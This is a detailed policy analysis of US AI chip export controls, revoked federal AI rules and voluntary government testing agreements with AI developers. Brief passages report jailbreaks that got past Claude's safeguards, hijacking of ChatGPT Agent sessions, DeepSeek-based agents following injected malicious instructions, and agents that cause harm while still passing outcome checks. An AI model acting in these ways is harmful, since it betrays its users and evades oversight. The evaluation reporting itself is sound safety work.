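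The rule also binds data centres that already have their chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an operator that starts renting significant capacity to Chinese companies needs permission even if it had no part in importing the hardware, and American ownership does not exempt it. Operators already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt if the exporter files a report.

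Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities, and describes a licence requirement for factories that make advanced chips for designers BIS has not approved or authorised.

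BIS also claimed in the rule's preamble that some of this had been illegal since 2023. The October 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads those words to include a Chinese company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Many had acted on the opposite reading, partly because BIS had stated in guidance that providing computing power was a service outside the export regulations.

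That guidance is also the rule's main legal weakness. The Export Control Reform Act covers goods, software and technology, but it does not obviously cover a foreign company renting out time on a machine. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over such rentals. The House passed the bill but it has not become law, so a data centre challenging the rule could cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power.

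### Megaspeed and the timing of the rule

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and large Nvidia customer, had been under investigation since 2024 over whether it diverted chips to China. Commerce agents asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times account in which Nvidia's legal team contacted the agents and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

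Pressure for action rose sharply on 29 October 2026, when the Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China called the accusation groundless. Huang acknowledged an affair with the former executive, resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November after President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. BIS released the rental rule four days after the resignation. Lawyers had long expected such a rule, and it came with 132 pages of text, so the scandal probably explains its timing better than its content. BIS also announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

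On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any item under American export controls, and Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that BIS will presume denial. Shipments already in transit had 30 days to arrive, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

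The effect of the Megaspeed listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that it would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, which are made in Taiwan, because BIS had left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the omission affects only weaker ones. This seems right about the law, but Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the listing mainly constrains other suppliers.

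These were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). For over a year, BIS had the power to blacklist companies but did not use it, and the government held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT.

### The chip bills in Congress

BIS can reverse any of these decisions as quickly as it made them. Three bills would put chip restrictions into statute:

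- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** as introduced, it would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences for China. A revised version would end Chinese access to the most advanced chips for good, whether by purchase or by remote use.
- **Chip Security Act:** it would require a way to tell which country an exported chip is in.
- **MATCH Act:** it would tighten restrictions on chipmaking equipment, including ASML's machines.

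Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a House committee advanced the AI OVERWATCH Act in January by 42 votes to 2, but that the House left comparable provisions out of its version of the annual defence authorisation act. Supporters then tried to add them while the two chambers negotiated the final text. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December to include all three provisions.

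As of 4 December 2026, the leaders have not released the final text and neither chamber has voted on it, so the bills are not yet binding. Their chances are good, because Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for half a century. But Nvidia, with help from the White House, kept a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the previous year's act.

The licence requirement for direct sales to China is still in force for now, but it has been loosened. The November rule did not withdraw the January policy, and Nvidia could resume H200 shipments under its existing licences if both governments allowed it. The restriction on overseas rentals is also in force, but it is so new that no one has tested it.

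### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

Smuggling is the first reason for doubt. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on press reports, traders' claims and the few cases that reach court. Even so, the median is seven times the number of H200s known to have arrived legally by August 2026.

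Prosecutors have caught some of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each. The case is evidence that officials enforce the controls and that their reach is limited.

Chinese developers still report a shortage. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and was allocated 16,000. He put Huawei's capacity for the year at about 750,000 chips, shared among all Chinese AI companies, and expected the shortage to last around three years. Liang was asking for money, so he had a motive to blame hardware for slow progress. But his account fits Tom's Hardware's report that DeepSeek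 had repeatedly failed to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia's.

Early in 2026, Epoch AI used its index of benchmark scores to measure how long Chinese developers took to match each American advance. The average since 2023 was seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. This does not show how long the lag would have been without controls, and it comes from years when the controls had large gaps. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had slowed to get around the 2022 rule, and other companies could buy H20s or rent better chips abroad. The seven-month lag is therefore weak evidence about what tighter controls would do.

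Critics, including Huang, argue that the controls help China in the long run by giving its chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia once had about 95 per cent of China's advanced chip market, and in 2026 Huang told investors that its share had fallen to zero. Chinese companies that would have bought Nvidia chips now buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the revenue and practice it needs to improve.

The events of 2026 weaken this argument. When the United States offered the H200, the Chinese government held back its companies' orders, and it had earlier discussed making them buy a quota of domestic chips first. It was protecting its chipmakers without relying on American controls. The controls may well have prompted it to start, in which case lifting them now would not undo the effect. Huawei still cannot meet demand, and the American restrictions on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory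 are meant to keep it from doing so. Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to run finished models, but the leading developers are still thought to train theirs on Nvidia hardware.

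## Two federal rules on AI models that were revoked in 2025

The chip controls mostly restrict Chinese companies, but the Biden administration also placed duties on the companies, most of them American, that train the largest models. Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required them to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required them to get a licence before sending certain models abroad, and it would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office and abandoned the rule less than four months later.

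### What Executive Order 14110 required

Most of the order instructed government agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policy, classes it as applying mainly to government. The important exception was Section 4.2, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies under the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law lets presidents direct industry towards military needs and demand information from it. Anyone who wilfully refuses such a demand faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

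The order (Federal Register, 2023) applied the duty to "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyber attacks or evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

The order also set a compute threshold, to apply until Commerce replaced it. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold was lower presumably because biological models are much smaller than language models and can be dangerous at that size.

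Developers had to report:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attackers;
- who owned and held the finished model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done in response.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if it was in one data centre, had fast enough internal connections and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic would reach that speed. At half their peak speed, they would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days.

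The duty to report test results was limited. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote its required guidance on red-team testing, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication, but a company that had run none had nothing to report. Section 4.2 also gave Commerce no power to stop the release of a model that did badly in testing.

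Another part of section 4.2 required Commerce to propose regulations that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. It required only a proposal, so it placed no duty on the companies.

### The reports and the plan to make them regular

In January 2024, at the end of the 90-day period, the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report information, including about their safety tests. The announcement shows that the government demanded reports, but not how many it received or what they contained. Companies can request confidential treatment of information they submit under the act, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that they didn't comply.

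Few language models could have triggered the reporting duty. Grok-3, the first that Epoch AI places above 10^26 operations, came out a month after the order was revoked. But the order also covered planned and ongoing training, so xAI may have had to report Grok-3 during its development. The biological threshold applied sooner. EvolutionaryScale says its protein model ESM3, released in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times that threshold.

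In September 2024, after a pilot survey, BIS proposed to make the reporting regular. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have added the reporting to the regulations under which BIS already surveys defence industries. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have notified BIS every quarter of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and of large computing clusters, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them further questions. In the announcement, quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commerce Department argued that the rule would help it keep pace with the technology and strengthen national defence.

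BIS had not issued a final version when Biden left office, so the proposal never bound anyone.

### The revocation of the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, almost 15 months after Biden signed it. The revocation ended the instructions to collect reports from developers and cluster owners and to write the cloud regulations. Three days later, Trump told agencies to identify what they had done under the order and undo anything that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI.

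Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that Biden had relied on a Cold War law about national defence. Critics doubted that a power meant for surveying defence suppliers could legally support continuous oversight of commercial software.

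The legal objection is stronger than the one about innovation, at least for section 4.2. A few very rich companies had to describe their plans and report the results of tests they had already run, which is unlikely to have slowed them much. The order itself required nobody to get permission, though a critic could reasonably object that the reports were a first step towards licensing.

Defenders of the reporting duty valued it because it gave officials early notice of dangerous capabilities. Without it, the government could learn of one before release only if the developer chose to share the information or someone leaked it. The Trump administration later took some interest in the same information. Its December 2025 order (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025) told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace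 conflicting state laws. A June 2026 order provided for limited government access to advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that this order expressly ruled out licensing, and that an earlier outline had given the government longer, 90 days, to assess the models.

### Country tiers and chip caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

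BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of president. Earlier chip rules had required licences for China and a few dozen other countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended the requirement to the whole world and then made exceptions, which depended on the country. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three groups:

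| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and France | No cap |
| Middle group | About 120 | Capped |
| Adversaries | Including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Barred |

For a country in the middle group, the basic cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A company running all 50,000 at half their peak speed could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month and a half. The cap would therefore have let each country train one or two frontier models, but not build an industry on the American scale.

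The cap had exceptions. A buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without it counting against its country's allowance. Data-centre companies that met security conditions could apply for approval to build more. Those from the United States and its close allies could get a single approval covering many countries if they kept most of their computing power in the allied group. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, the rule aimed to deny adversaries the means to train advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

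### The licence for model weights

The rule's other main provision applied to the models' weights. Executive Order 14110 defined a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model gives good answers. The finished set, often hundreds of billions of numbers or more, fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Anyone who copies it gets the result of a very expensive training run for almost nothing and can remove the model's safeguards with a little further training.

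BIS created a control number, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. BIS left out open-weight models, since anyone can download them, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. A developer would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in the United States and its close allies. A foreign direct product rule would also have covered some weights produced abroad with controlled chips.

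These were the first export controls on AI model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. Unlike the reporting duty, the control required developers to get permission before exporting weights, and a breach could have brought heavy penalties under the Export Control Reform Act. But it applied only to moving the weights, so a company could keep a model in an American data centre and sell access to it over the internet, which is how most developers of closed models sell them anyway. Developers also already had strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, and a licensing rule would not stop theft. The control would have mattered most to a company that wanted to run its best model in a data centre in the middle group of countries, perhaps in the Persian Gulf.

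### Non-enforcement in 2025 and repeal in 2026

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, or until January 2026 for some provisions. Some lawyers expected the rule to survive in some form. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) advised companies to start preparing, because the concerns behind the rule would still motivate Trump's officials.

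On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and that its officials would not enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau argued that the requirements were too complex and bureaucratic, and that they would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with other countries. The diplomatic complaint had some force, because the rule placed Poland, Switzerland and Israel in the capped group and treated members of the European Union differently from one another.

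BIS did not repeal anything until 18 months after the announcement. In June 2025 Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told an advisory committee that the situation was "really scary" and that she would advise companies to comply with the rules as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). BIS then drafted a replacement that would also have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but the government withdrew the draft in March 2026, as Eastland (2026) reports in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*.

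Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to examine the May 2025 announcement. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), issued on 12 May, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect because BIS had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it. It also found that the blanket refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion. According to Pillsbury, BIS did not indicate whether it would now submit the refusal to Congress. The finding did not make BIS enforce the Diffusion Rule.

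BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same regulation that restricted renting chips abroad. BIS (2026) did not mention the repeal in its press release. The repeal removed the worldwide chip licence, the model-weight control and several of the exceptions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept two parts of the old rule: a licence exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

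The Diffusion Rule was in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced its central licence requirements. Some companies may have changed their plans in early 2025 in expectation of the rule, but such changes would be hard to detect.

In May 2025 a lawyer writing in the National Law Review criticised BIS for dropping the Diffusion Rule before it had a replacement. He warned that no American export control would then limit the renting of computing power through the cloud. Chinese companies did rent chips in Southeast Asia on a large scale, and BIS eventually restricted the practice. The November 2026 threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders, and WilmerHale expects more companies to reach it. These developments support the defenders' case for controlling foreign data centres, but not necessarily their case for capping chip exports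 to 120 countries.

BIS has not replaced the general control on model weights, although the government did use export law on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### Why both measures ended so quickly

Congress never voted on the reporting duty or the Diffusion Rule, so President Trump could end both without a vote. BIS needed a new regulation to repeal the Diffusion Rule, but a press release was enough to stop the rule from constraining anyone.

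A weak legal basis only partly explains the revocations. BIS also issued the 2022 and 2023 chip controls under the Export Control Reform Act, and Trump kept them, though he later loosened them. Both parties supported restricting China. The Diffusion Rule also restricted friendly countries, and Morrison Foerster records protests against it from industry and American allies. The reporting duty fell mainly on American companies and was part of an order that Republicans had campaigned against.

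Both cases support the sceptics' claim that AI governance does not last, at least where it consists of duties that the executive branch imposes on American developers. They are much weaker evidence about statutes such as California's and New York's, which a president cannot revoke alone.

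## Testing agreements between AI companies and governments

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, American developers no longer had to tell the federal government what their safety tests had found. Government testers in the United States and Britain still examined new models with the companies' permission. The practice grew out of public promises companies made in 2023, and by May 2026 five leading American developers had signed testing agreements with the US government. These promises and agreements belong under "never binding" because a developer that withholds a model breaks no law. Their defenders argue that they still constrain companies.

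### Public promises in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised at the White House to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The text did not specify how long outside testers would have with a model or what test results should delay its release.

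At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, several governments and leading AI developers agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. Five months later, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had still not given the British institute early access to their upcoming models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Part of the difficulty is that developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so early testers may examine a version that differs from the final product.

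At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that named the risks it would find intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below its own thresholds. On paper, this second promise goes further than California's disclosure law. But each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and commits to considering outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft framework by the February deadline. It then missed its own May deadline for the final version, published it in August, and faced no penalty for the delay.

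### The agreements with the US institute

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute announced that it would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. It would also do joint research with the companies and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement mentioned no minimum testing period, no penalty for withholding a model and no power to delay a release.

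It also did not mention how a party could leave, though either side can normally abandon such a memorandum. The British government's memorandum with OpenAI, signed in July 2025, is expressly not legally binding. The American institute has already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic once, to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

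Three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements provide for tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings. Companies often hand over versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part. This testing gives the government deeper access than the reports that Executive Order 14110 required. Like the 2024 announcement, the 2026 announcement doesn't mention deadlines, penalties or terms for leaving, and it describes any resulting product improvements as voluntary.

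### New names and a smaller role

In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the government announced that the institute would focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Testing continued under the new names and still covered cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, the dangers the institutes test for most.

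The government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The head of NIST is now its acting director. CAISI's budget is 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

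By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is President Trump's executive order of 29 September, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

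### What the tests found

In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were the first published tests under the 2024 agreements. For part of the cyber assessment, the American institute gave each model a set of software tools and 40 public hacking exercises, in which it had to exploit a weakness to find hidden text. Claude solved 32.5 per cent of them and o1 solved 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best older model in the comparison. The testers also tried publicly known ways of getting around Claude's safeguards, and most worked.

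The institutes published these results four weeks after Anthropic released its model and 13 days after OpenAI released o1. The companies saw the findings before the public did, so the dates alone do not prove that the tests came too late to matter. But neither company is known to have delayed or changed its release because of them.

A 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent had a clearer effect. This OpenAI product browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security weaknesses in it. When the testers combined them with a method of misleading the agent, they could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. UK AISI examined the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of flaws, and OpenAI changed its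 safeguards in response to some of them. These tests count as governance by Derja's standard because they changed a product's design. But the CAISI fix came after the launch, so it did not affect whether OpenAI released the product.

CAISI needed no agreement for its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, because the Chinese company publishes its models' weights and CAISI could run them on its own machines. It compared the models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one experiment, CAISI placed malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read for their tasks. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents based on the American models. DeepSeek had released its models weeks or months before the evaluation. Testers can always examine an open-weight model after its release, but by then they have little chance of preventing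 harm, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were unreleased when tested, according to NIST. Most of the results are not public, so a company could have delayed a release after a bad result, or ignored the result, without outsiders knowing.

The tests have technical limits too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only whether the agent reached the right result, such as a correctly booked flight. An agent can pass that check after doing something harmful along the way, and testers will miss the harm unless they examine every step.

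### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that made the process for early government access more formal. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology industry leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The signed order cut the review period from the draft's 90 days to at most 30, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

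Section 3 of the order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to produce two things:

- **A classified benchmark.** The agencies measure how good a model is at cyber operations and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses it and becomes a "covered frontier model".
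- **A voluntary framework.** A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", and it can work with the government to choose those partners.

The partners matter because the order is mainly about defence. An AI model that finds security flaws can help hospitals, banks and utilities repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. The order also directs CISA to make covered models available to such organisations where appropriate, and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes.

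This test measures what a model can do, unlike a compute threshold. Because the NSA's limit is secret, it is also harder to game than the published limit that Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under. But a developer cannot work out whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats companies alike. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's public criteria.

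The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company that offered three days would stay within the framework. The order attaches no consequence to a bad result and does not call for the developer to fix a problem or wait before releasing the model.

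Under its last provision on the subject, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. The Next Web points out that a company can decline to take part without penalty. But the clause limits only the powers that section 3 could create, so it did not stop the government from using export law, a separate power, against two Anthropic models the same month.

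### The unpublished framework

The agencies' deadline was Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and reportedly Google to discuss it the next day. It did not disclose what the tests would measure, how officials would report the results or whether they would publish any, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026).

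The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There appears to be no public list of the companies that have joined. Neither an invitation to the August meeting nor an agreement with CAISI, which is a separate arrangement, is evidence that a company has joined.

The order does not name CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department, through NIST, only a consulting role. OpenAI asked the administration in August to put Commerce's AI specialists at the centre of any cyber testing. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the broader shift towards national security officials favours secrecy and executive discretion, and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

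Classified testing can be justified where a published result would help attackers. But it prevents the public from learning whether a company cooperated, how the model performed and whether anyone acted on the findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar complaint, arguing that the outputs of AI systems should rest on verifiable evidence and not entirely on faith in institutions.

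### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, for cyber, biological and chemical risks among others.
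2. An internal team checks that the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the reports from the internal team and the auditor.

According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the internal controls should also prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. The accord went further than the July 2023 commitments, which included neither a board committee nor a standing auditor. All four of its layers are either inside the company or paid by it, and none of them is government testing.

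Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord creates no legal duty, though its text allows for the measures to become law later. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. A month later, the Associated Press found that the administration had still not explained how it would monitor companies' compliance with the accord.

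The two sides agreed on dates on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies are to do:

| By | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
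| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The dates make it easier than it was under the 2023 commitments to see whether a company has kept its promises. Some of the wording remains soft, since the companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting on time. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carries a Semafor report that still calls the accord nonbinding. As of 4 December, none of the dates has arrived, so nobody can yet judge the companies' compliance.

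An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason not to upset it. Financial auditors have the same problem, but securities law specifies what they must check and sets penalties for some failures, and the accord has no equivalent. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, also asked in the Associated Press story what role is left for government testers if companies rely on their own evaluators.

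### Whether voluntary access binds in practice

The companies' signatures show how far voluntary arrangements have spread among the main American developers:

| Company | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Testing agreement with the US institute | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | August 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | August 2024 | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | May 2026 | Yes |
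| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | May 2026 | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | May 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Not by 24 June 2026 | Yes |

One could argue from this table that voluntary access binds in practice. Companies signed without any legal duty to do so, and several then let officials test models with the safeguards removed. On this view, a company that refused would risk losing government contracts, damaging its reputation or provoking a law it would like much less.

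Procurement is potentially the strongest of these pressures, because the federal government is a large customer and can stop buying. In 2026 it put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It did so even though Anthropic was one of the first two companies to sign a testing agreement and had cooperated with government testers for years. This shows that the government is willing to use its buying power against an AI company, but there is no comparable case of a company losing contracts because it withheld a model from testing.

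Reputational pressure has worked slowly at best. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, and it told Time magazine that it had given UK AISI access only after the release. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but the model stayed on sale. Google signed an agreement with CAISI nine months later. The criticism may have helped, though by then the US government was also pressing developers to cooperate.

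Meta held out for longer. It promised at the White House in 2023 to allow outside testing, but almost three years later the White House was publicly urging it to submit its models for review, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. OpenAI, Google and others were already taking part. Most companies face less pressure than this over a voluntary scheme, yet Meta stayed out until at least late June, which shows that a large developer could withstand such pressure for a long time.

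Fear of regulation should give companies the most reason to comply when regulation looks likely. The administration has weakened its own position because its June order rules out using the framework to create a licensing system. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the signing of the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. State legislatures and Congress can still threaten the companies with laws, and the accord mentions that possibility. The companies may have signed partly to make such laws seem unnecessary. If so, they would have less reason to comply once the threat had passed.

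Companies' self-interest explains the pattern of access better than any of these pressures. Government testers bring classified knowledge about weapons and cyber attacks that companies cannot easily get elsewhere. They find flaws at no charge, and a company can mention the test when it launches the model. This would explain why OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It also suggests that access will fail when the public most needs a test, because a company that is racing to release a model or expects an embarrassing result has the most to lose from an early one.

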